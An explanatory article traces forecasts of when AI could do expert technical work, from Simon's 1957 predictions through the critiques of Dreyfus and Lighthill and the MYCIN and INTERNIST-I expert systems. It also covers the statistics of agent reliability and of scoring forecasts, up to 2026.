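# When AI can be trusted with expert technical work: forecasts and their record, 1957 to 2026

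## What it means to trust an AI with expert work, and how to score a forecast of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that otherwise take human thought. Since 1957, people in and around the field have predicted when machines would do the work of trained specialists, such as proving theorems, diagnosing disease or writing software. Many of the predicted dates passed with little progress, while some forecasts were too cautious and machines did the work years earlier than experts expected. Current forecasts are about AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text) and tools such as a web browser or a code editor to do jobs that take many steps. Several prominent forecasts for agents are for 2027 or 2028.

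Forecasts of this kind often treat expert-level performance and autonomous work as one event, though the first can come long before the second. A machine performs at expert level when it does a task at least as well as a qualified practitioner by some stated measure. This takes capability, which is what a system can do on at least some attempts. Work is autonomous when people use the results without checking each one or standing by to step in. This also takes reliability, which means getting the task right repeatedly and under changed conditions. The deployment lag is the time from the first expert-level demonstration to routine unsupervised use, and a forecaster who correctly predicts the demonstration can still be wrong by decades about when that use begins.

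### Four milestones

A claim such as "AI will replace radiologists" (the doctors who read X-rays and other scans) can mean any of four things:

1. A demonstration at expert level. In a test, the software reads a set of scans at least as well as radiologists do.
2. Use under supervision. Hospitals run the software on real patients, and a radiologist reviews its output before anyone acts on it.
3. Unsupervised use in a limited setting. For some defined class of scans, the software's report goes out and no radiologist looks at the images.
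4. Replacement of most practitioners. Software does most of the work that radiologists used to do, and most of their posts are gone.

They tend to come in this order, but they don't have to. Where mistakes do little harm, a cheap system can replace people even if it falls short of expert standard. A profession can survive a machine that does its central task well if lower prices bring in more work or if the job includes other tasks.

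The forecast "AI will replace radiologists by the end of 2026", scored in December 2026, is true if it is read as a claim about demonstrations or about supervised use. The demonstrations came years early, when research teams reported software that matched radiologists on particular kinds of scan. Supervised use is also established. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared another program that helps its user find abnormalities on chest X-rays.

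Scoring becomes debatable with unsupervised use. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a European certification that the company Vara obtained in September 2026. It allows Vara's software to report normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. If permission is enough, the forecast came true three months before its deadline, but if the test is routine use, somebody would have to count the exams reported this way.

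The forecast is false as a claim about replacement, as an FDA decision from the same year shows. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that in June the agency gave a special status for promising new devices to a tool that writes preliminary report text for chest X-rays. Because the text is preliminary, someone still has to finish it.

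### Why a good average is not enough

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may fail on the same recognisable tenth every time, so that its user can avoid giving it those tasks, or on a different tenth each day, so that the user has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they criticise the usual practice of reporting one average score and split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

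The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Say a task has n necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole task comes out right is p^n. When p is 0.99, that chance is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the length at which it drops below one half. To have a 99% chance of finishing a hundred steps without an error, the agent must get each step right 99.99% of the time.

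The Oxford researcher Toby Ord worked out a continuous version in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model assumes that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, so doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. The longest task an agent can do with 99% success is then about one seventieth as long as the longest it can do with 50% success. Ord found that the model fitted data on agents doing mostly software and research-engineering tasks about as well as the more complicated curve then in use.

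The formula p^n leaves out recovery, so it underestimates the chance of success when the agent, or something around it, catches and repairs errors along the way. If p stays at 0.99 but the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective risk per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing a hundred steps rises from 37% to about 90%. The ability to recover from errors can therefore matter more than the ability to avoid them.

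The other weak assumption is that errors are independent. If each of a hundred steps has a 1% error rate, the share of runs with no errors could be anywhere from zero, if every run has exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. Real agents' errors seem to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results from SWE-agent, a system for editing code. With the model GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop may be a selection effect, because edits are more likely to fail on hard problems.

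In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-risk model. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted a new analysis of the same kind of data, in which the risk of failure fell as a task went on, for every AI model. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than the constant-risk model predicts, and worse on short ones. An earlier measurement also suggests that they do worse on short tasks. The constant-risk model implies that the task length an agent can manage with 80% success is about a third of the length it can manage with 50%, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, found it to be a quarter to a sixth. Ord now calls the length for 99% success deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of twenty.

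Even the fall in risk may not be real. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same pattern, because the hard ones fail early and leave the easy ones. Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally difficult when it is part of a longer job. In four experiments with two openly available models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Longer lists in the instructions accounted for the largest part of the effect. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason not to measure p on short exercises and then raise it to the power of n.

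### How many clean trials it takes

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. An agent with failure rate f has a (1 − f)^n chance of passing n trials in a row. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials if the agent never fails, or about 4,700 if it fails once.

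Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that have not yet appeared. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculates that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. That is a weaker claim than "the drug is safe", and recruiting the patients took two years.

The usual tests of AI agents are tiny by comparison. One of the two test sets that Rabanser and colleagues used has 165 tasks, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.8%. The other, a simulation of airline customer service, has 26 tasks after those with errors were removed, and a perfect score there would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 11%. (The 11% comes from the exact formula, because the rule is an approximation for samples above about 30.)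 They ran each task five times, which provides a good deal of information about consistency but is not equivalent to testing 130 different tasks, because the repeats share whatever is peculiar to the task.

The rule breaks down if the trials are unlike the real work. Three thousand clean runs on tidy, well-specified problems bound the failure rate only for problems of that kind, and the AI could fail ten times as often on the messy ones that customers bring. Unnoticed failures distort the calculation just as badly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients it covered for how long. Thoroughness is hard to judge when an AI writes plausible text, because its errors are easy to miss. Developers may also replace a model every few months, a difficulty that drugs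 do not have, and evidence about the old version applies to the new one only as far as the two behave alike.

Some fields require failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could fly the three billion hours needed to establish that rate by testing alone, so engineers in such fields rely on analysis of how parts fail, backups and limits to the damage. Testing driverless cars poses the same problem, with miles in place of trials.

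### The cost of an error and the cost of a check

How reliable a system must be before it can be trusted depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much work it takes to check for one.

Suppose an undetected error causes a loss L, checking one output costs c, and the system errs with probability e. Using an output unchecked then costs e × L on average, while checking it costs c. If we ignore the cost of repairs and assume the check catches every error, skipping the check is cheaper when e is below c/L. If a lawyer's ten-minute check of a contract summary costs $50 and a missed error costs $5,000, the threshold is 1%. With the same software and the same check, the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000 if a missed error costs $5 million.

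By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below c/L takes about 3L/c trials without an error. Checking each one costs c, so the total is about 3L, or three times the loss from one error, whatever a check costs. That is $15,000 in the first case and $15 million in the second. A large organisation that already supervises the system gets this evidence as a by-product, but it still has to wait. At a hundred summaries a day, the 300,000 trials in the second case take more than eight years. This wait is part of the deployment lag, and no improvement in capability removes it.

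The sum treats a loss as money that averages out. Patients and regulators often want a wider safety margin than this allows, and they are right to when errors could be catastrophic. The sum also assumes that the checker catches every error. A tired reviewer who catches only half of them provides half the benefit for the same cost, which makes dropping the review look attractive even though the software has not improved.

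How reliable an AI must be to be useful depends partly on how easily its work can be checked. Some tasks are verifiable, meaning that a quick automatic test settles whether the result is right. A program called a proof checker can confirm a formal mathematical proof, and good tests can do much the same for some code. On these tasks, even a system that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is useful, since the user can let it try until a result passes. People can act on that result without reading it because they trust the checker. Other tasks can be checked only by doing the work again. A second careful reading of a scan takes about as long as the first, so using an AI under supervision saves little time, and the gain comes only when it works unsupervised.

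The middle ground explains much of how people use AI now. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. With that review, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a good assistant. If the same agent handled refunds with nobody checking its work, its failures would directly affect customers.

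### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a stated test for later judging it right or wrong. "AI will replace radiologists" has none. A usable version might be "By 31 December 2028, in at least one country, most routine breast-screening exams will receive a final report that no radiologist has seen, according to the national screening programme's statistics." This version includes a quantity, a date, a source and a milestone.

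A date and a number aren't enough to make a forecast scorable. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their projects with AI agents by the end of 2027. To score that forecast, someone must decide what counts as a project, whether merging two projects counts as a cancellation, and who keeps the list. Gartner also reports that 17% of organisations have deployed agents, a figure that covers both agents whose every action an employee approves and agents that run overnight unsupervised.

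Before a forecast's date arrives, the best check on it is usually how similar forecasts turned out. A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 5 of 20 comparable forecasts came true on time, the base rate is 25%, and anyone who gives the next one a 90% chance should explain how it differs from those 20.

It is hard to decide which past forecasts are comparable. A forecast that agents will do unsupervised software engineering by 2028 could be grouped with all past forecasts about AI, with forecasts by people who sell the product, with forecasts made only two years ahead, or with forecasts about verifiable tasks. Each class may give a different rate, and there is no formula for choosing the right one. One can name the class before counting, then check how much the rate changes with a different class. Small classes are also weaker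 evidence than they seem. If none of ten past forecasts came true, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning that gave the rule of three.

### The hype cycle as a reference class

People who discuss AI's prospects often refer to the hype cycle, a pattern in which public expectations of a technology rise beyond its actual use and then fall. Gartner has published a yearly chart of it since 1995, on which new technologies climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rise gently to a plateau of everyday use. Gartner says that the cycle often takes three to five years and that some innovations drop out before the end. The curve can reassure people during a slump because it seems to imply that a recovery will follow.

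Gartner's hype cycle charts give it little support. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed over twenty years of them in a 2016 essay, reprinted in part in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). On the first chart, from 1995, he found object-oriented programming, which became so common that nobody remarks on it, and "emergent computing", which vanished. Speech recognition looked almost finished but took decades more. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's placements had held up "not that well." According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post on his findings, he also concluded that many technologies die and that major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

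Academic work broadly agrees. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the curve in Gartner's databases and found patterns that did not fit the firm's reports. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) covers internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concludes that patterns of hype vary a lot between technologies.

In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. Perhaps a fifth of the technologies went through the whole sequence from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Cloud computing and solar power rose with little or no bust. Six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough never came out. These figures are rough because a position on the chart is an analyst's judgement of the public mood, which the business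 professor Ethan Mollick called "vibe-based data" in the same article.

Still, they provide a base rate, and it is less comforting than the curve suggests. Technologies in a slump have recovered about 40% of the time. Excitement doesn't always lead to a crash either, as cloud computing shows. Both patterns concern adoption, and people can adopt a technology while still checking every output.

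## The first predictions and the automation scare, 1957 to 1973

The best-known early forecasts about AI come from a banquet speech. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, told the Operations Research Society of America that there were now machines that think, learn and create. He expected that in a "visible future" they would be able to handle every kind of problem that people had applied their minds to. Simon had prepared the talk with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and they published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

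The speech contained four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

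### How the four predictions turned out

The chess prediction is the easiest to judge, and it came true about thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*). The date is debatable. The title was not at stake, and Crocker (1997) objected in an internet forum post, *Re*, that IBM had tuned the machine to beat one man and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds. These objections move the date by a decade at most, since the program Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. ChessBase puts the best programs' ratings at almost 4,000 today, up from roughly 1,400 in 1970, while no human has reached 2,900.

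In an issue dated the day after Simon's speech, the chess columnist of The Spectator (1957) reported a similar forecast from a friend, who said a machine would "make mincemeat" of him within a decade.

The theorem is harder to date. Simon said in 1994 that a computer had met this prediction by 1967, but did not name the theorem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had examined one candidate in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter had found a short proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and an admiring reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around the year 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that few experts would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but machines were not doing so by then.

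In 1976 a computer checked the many cases in the proof of the four-colour theorem, but two mathematicians had designed the proof. The Robbins problem, an algebra question open from the 1930s until software solved it in 1996, is a better candidate for fulfilling the prediction, and *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 forum post, also mentions it. But a person had stated the theorem, and few people outside the specialty would call it important. A strict judge would not consider the prediction fulfilled until the 2020s.

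The music prediction may have been true before Simon made it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long parts of the speech, in which he mentioned that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music and that a competent judge found the result "aesthetically interesting". In Stewart's *Omni Interview* (1994), he defended the prediction by saying that he had played records of this music to several professional musicians without telling them what it was, and that they found it aesthetically interesting. But the forecast had been about critics and "considerable aesthetic value", which is a higher standard than the one the music had, by his account, already met when he gave the speech.

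Psychologists took up computer models much more slowly than Simon expected. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was still running no simulations of thought in 1969, although its co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. In the mid-1960s its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. The idea that thinking is computation spread through the study of memory and reasoning in the late 1970s, with the arrival of personal computers, and a loose version of Simon's prediction arguably came true then. Simon conceded in 1994 that one could quibble about the word "most", which has never been true of psychology as a whole, including its clinical and social branches.

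By Simon's own count, three of the four predictions came true on time, and he was off "by a factor of four" on chess. This amounted to a new forecast of 1997, which turned out to be right. On an ordinary reading of his 1957 words, the musical prediction is arguable and the other three had failed by November 1967. Simon never conceded this. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called the predictions a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again.

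### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This forecast of capability failed completely. People usually quote it without the surrounding sentences, which Muehlhauser (2016) included in a review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. In them, Simon said that people would still work, keeping the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

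Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That forecast was also wrong if a generation is 25 or 30 years.

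Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. He immediately denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. The article's errors give good reason to believe him. The reporter, Brad Darrach, misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying from office to office when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky said that at the time he shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that view before 1981.

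The British mathematician I. J. Good left the best record of a forecaster pushing back his date. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain, if it came within a century at all, would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 his guess had moved 16 years later, to 1994, plus or minus ten years.

### Why the optimists believed it

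These people had built things that worked. The Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw, looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose steps that reduced the difference between its current expression and its goal, rather than trying every possible sequence of steps. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers gave it.

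Their next program, the General Problem Solver, applied the method outside logic. Simon's example was getting to the airport. The program finds a difference in location of twenty miles, looks up what reduces such a difference, and selects a taxi. Calling a taxi requires a telephone, so finding one becomes the next problem. Simon thought human thinking consists of this selective search. If so, a machine that could do it for logic already had the essential part, and other fields would need only different rules of thumb. When the mathematician Richard Bellman objected to using words such as "think" for machines, Simon and Newell replied in their *Letter to the Editor* (1958) that they meant exactly what the words mean for humans.

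Minsky, McCarthy and two colleagues were equally confident in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on at least one major problem, such as the use of language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that this was a reasonable prediction at the time. The organisers had a record of turning complicated problems into working models, and computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people could do. Nobody yet had reason to suspect that understanding a plain English sentence would be much harder for a machine than advanced mathematics.

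But the evidence from the Logic Theorist was weaker than it looked. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus rightly concluded that the theorems came from a part of logic simple enough for mechanical methods, and that proving them therefore revealed little about problems where such methods fail.

### Why small successes did not grow

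Researchers ran into the combinatorial explosion almost everywhere. Suppose a chess player has about 32 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side leads to 32 × 32, or roughly a thousand, possible positions. Two moves by each side lead to a million, and three to a billion. If a computer examines every position, making it a thousand times faster lets it look only one full move further ahead. A program that works on a small problem can become useless when the problem gets slightly bigger.

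Rules of thumb help by discarding most of the possibilities, but someone has to know which ones to discard. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner. Simon gave two explanations for the failed forecast. He told Stewart that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. In remarks that Vox (2003) reposted in *Article*, he said that the early machines were too slow. The second explanation is better. Computer manufacturers put considerable resources into chess because a win would be good advertising, and Deep Blue's victory still needed forty years of growth in computing power.

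By 1954 programmers could put a dictionary into a computer, and many researchers thought a working translation system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", where the box is a child's toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen because toy boxes don't fit into writing pens, but no dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and there are millions like it. Five US agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in ten years. In 1966 an advisory committee found that machines could not translate general scientific text and would not do so soon, and the government cancelled the funding.

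### The automation scare

The American public worried more about automation in factories and offices than about theorem provers. Unemployment reached about 7% in 1961, and the next year President Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the decade. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers and automatic machines would produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers, and it proposed that everyone receive an income as a right.

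Congress responded by creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported in February 1966. It concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. Output per hour was growing by about 3% a year, compared with 2% before the war, and the commission thought demand could keep up if the government managed the economy properly. It blamed the recent unemployment mainly on weak demand. It also acknowledged the harm to people whose jobs disappeared, and recommended a minimum family income and public employment for those who could find no other work.

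The commission was right about the following years. Unemployment was already down to about 4%, and the number of Americans in work rose from about 73 million in 1966 to 99 million in 1980, the end of Simon's twenty-year forecast. But these figures can't show what would have happened to employment if Simon had been right, because machines in 1980 could do only a small part of the work he had expected.

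### Two critics and their own forecasts

Dreyfus wrote his attack for the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell had also worked. He saw the same pattern of early success, bold claims and then unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He thought it came from three things that people do and digital computers can't. People stay vaguely aware of a whole situation while they concentrate on part of it, separate the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity. A chess program, for example, needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and who is ahead, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program must therefore use either a crude definition or a circular one, while a human player defines the word only as far as the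 position requires.

He then sorted mental tasks by how well computers could do them. Rote association and simple formal systems, such as draughts and elementary logic, were within reach. Chess, Go and advanced mathematics were mostly out of reach, and ordinary language was entirely out of reach. This was an excellent forecast for the next ten or twenty years. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions astoundingly prescient and point out that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than an outsider by any reasonable measure of expertise.

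Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers can ever do. Muehlhauser suggests a kinder reading, that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of his time. This reading fits translation and Go, where success came decades later from programs that learn from examples, but it does not fit chess. Deep Blue won largely by the method that Dreyfus had called limited in principle, searching ahead and scoring positions with human-made rules, on much faster hardware. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert had complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist, and on chess Papert was right. Dreyfus also lost a chess game to an MIT program not long after he had mocked the machines.

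The second critic, the mathematician James Lighthill, had more influence over funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an outsider's opinion to help it decide which AI projects to support, as McCarthy explains in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, and he spent two months on the task. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), which the council published in 1973, divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and the building of robots and general problem solvers, which was supposed to connect the other two. He found modest achievements in the first two areas and almost none in the third. Programs succeeded only where people had put in detailed knowledge of the subject, as in DENDRAL, which worked out possible structures for a molecule from laboratory measurements. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but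 two universities.

Lighthill compared AI unfavorably with ordinary engineering. Smith's Aviation had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system, which the regulator certified after requiring a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate by trial alone would take 30 million landings without a failure. By contrast, the best chess programs played only at the level of an English county club player.

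Lighthill's own forecasts had a mixed record. He thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learn and handle a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, and he was right. He also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using software to read handwritten cheques. According to the *Lighthill report* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, he expected researchers to abandon the robot-building category within 25 years, but they did not.

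### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser checked the original sources to see whether Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were typical of their field. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it by quoting the same few forecasts. Most early publications on AI contained no forecast of when machines would match people. A later collection of 65 individual forecasts includes only five that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish forecasts.

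Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected a long period in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines would not do much military thinking alone until 1980. That would leave perhaps 15 years for such a partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait.

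The first survey came only in 1972, after much of the disappointment. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Most were more cautious than Simon had been in 1960, but about three in five expected such a machine by 2022, and none had been built by then.

Muehlhauser also asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the optimists' view if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours and spent most of that time talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have been closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits he can't know this, since he read Dreyfus already knowing how the next fifty years had gone.

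## Expert systems: expert-level test results without replacement, 1970s to early 1990s

Lighthill had noticed that AI programs did well only where people had put in detailed knowledge of the subject. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's who had helped build DENDRAL, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If a program's strength came from the knowledge people put into it, researchers could stop looking for a general method of reasoning and write down what specialists know. The resulting programs became known as expert systems, and by the end of the 1970s one had matched specialists in a blinded test.

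### From facts to a conclusion

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules that engineers have collected from specialists, and an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to a case. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. A simplified rule in its style might be:

> IF the infection is meningitis, AND the patient had headaches for at least a week before coming to hospital, AND no bacteria are visible in the spinal fluid, THEN there is some evidence (0.4) that the cause is tuberculosis.

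The wording and the number are invented, but *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) does mention a week of headaches as a subtle sign of tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

The engine works backwards from the question of which organisms could be causing the infection. It finds every rule whose THEN part names an organism and checks whether the IF part is true. Other rules may settle whether the infection is meningitis. No rule can supply the length of the headaches, so the program prompts the doctor, who types in nine days. The laboratory saw no bacteria. All three conditions hold, so the program records tuberculosis with a certainty of 0.4.

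These certainties are rough weights rather than probabilities. If the doctor is 0.8 sure about the headaches, and that is the least certain of the rule's conditions, the program multiplies the rule's 0.4 by 0.8 and records 0.32. If the doctor is sure, and a separate rule contributes 0.5 because a relative has tuberculosis, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. Once the program has a list of plausible organisms, it looks for drugs that cover them all and checks for allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug. A doctor who doubts the advice can ask for an explanation.

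### MYCIN and INTERNIST-I on trial

An early test of MYCIN had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer and often disagreed about the right treatment. For the 1979 study, a physician who did not know how the program worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

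The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty, 62.5% for the best faculty member and 30% for the student. By this measure, MYCIN performed at expert level, and the test was better designed than many later tests of AI.

The test was also small. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of eighty. It chose drugs that worked against the actual organism in all ten cases, but so did three of the faculty and the patients' own doctors, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The raters still disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the eight raters would have done, but the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug as well. A hospital therefore had no agreed answer to use in checking such advice.

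INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. It was modelled on the physician Jack Myers, who says in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that people jokingly called it "Jack in the box". For each disease, the program listed findings, with numbers for how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. A finding that occurred in only one disease added 80 points to that disease's score. An expected finding that was absent subtracted up to 30 points, and a finding that the disease couldn't explain subtracted up to 40. When one diagnosis led its nearest competitor by 90 points, the program accepted it, set aside the findings it explained, and started again on the rest.

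In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the INTERNIST-1 program on 19 hard cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published in 1969. In these cases, a doctor worked through the evidence in front of colleagues before a pathologist gave the diagnoses. The patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

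| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital's doctors | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-I did nearly as well as the doctors who had treated the patients but much worse than the discussants. However, the researchers had excluded 23 of the 42 cases they looked at, because each involved a major disease that was not yet in the knowledge base. This was fair as a test of the program's reasoning, but a hospital can't exclude such patients, and INTERNIST-I could not have got any of those 23 cases completely right.

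The program's most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one patient, it attributed low blood potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium, but its disease profiles listed causes and effects together. It also could not account for the order in which symptoms appeared or withdraw a diagnosis once it had accepted one. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

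### Why hospitals did not adopt them

MYCIN passed its test but never entered routine use. The most practical reason was the amount of typing it required. In a transcript from SAILDART (1981), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, the program had only just linked the patient's spinal-fluid cultures to meningitis when it reached its eighteenth question. INTERNIST-I required even more typing. In the sample case that Miller and colleagues printed, the user entered 65 findings before the program asked its first question, each in the program's own vocabulary of about 3,550 terms. Few hospitals kept records that a computer could read, so someone had to retype what was already on paper.

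The doctor had also done much of the work before consulting MYCIN, by examining the patient, noticing the rash or stiff neck, and suspecting a serious infection. MYCIN covered only blood infections and meningitis, and widening a program's scope was slow. After 15 person-years of work, INTERNIST-I covered about 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in its field. The programs' knowledge also went out of date. Doctors had begun to prefer the antibiotic nafcillin to methicillin, for example, after reports that methicillin could damage the kidneys, and somebody had to edit the rules for every such change.

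Yu and colleagues did not settle MYCIN's legal implications, its cost, or whether doctors would accept it. Liability was probably a smaller obstacle to its use than the typing it required. A doctor who signed the prescription remained responsible for it. The legal question becomes serious when nobody reviews the advice, and MYCIN never reached that stage. Under supervision, it offered a busy doctor little, since the doctor had to collect the same facts, spend extra time entering them, and still answer for the result.

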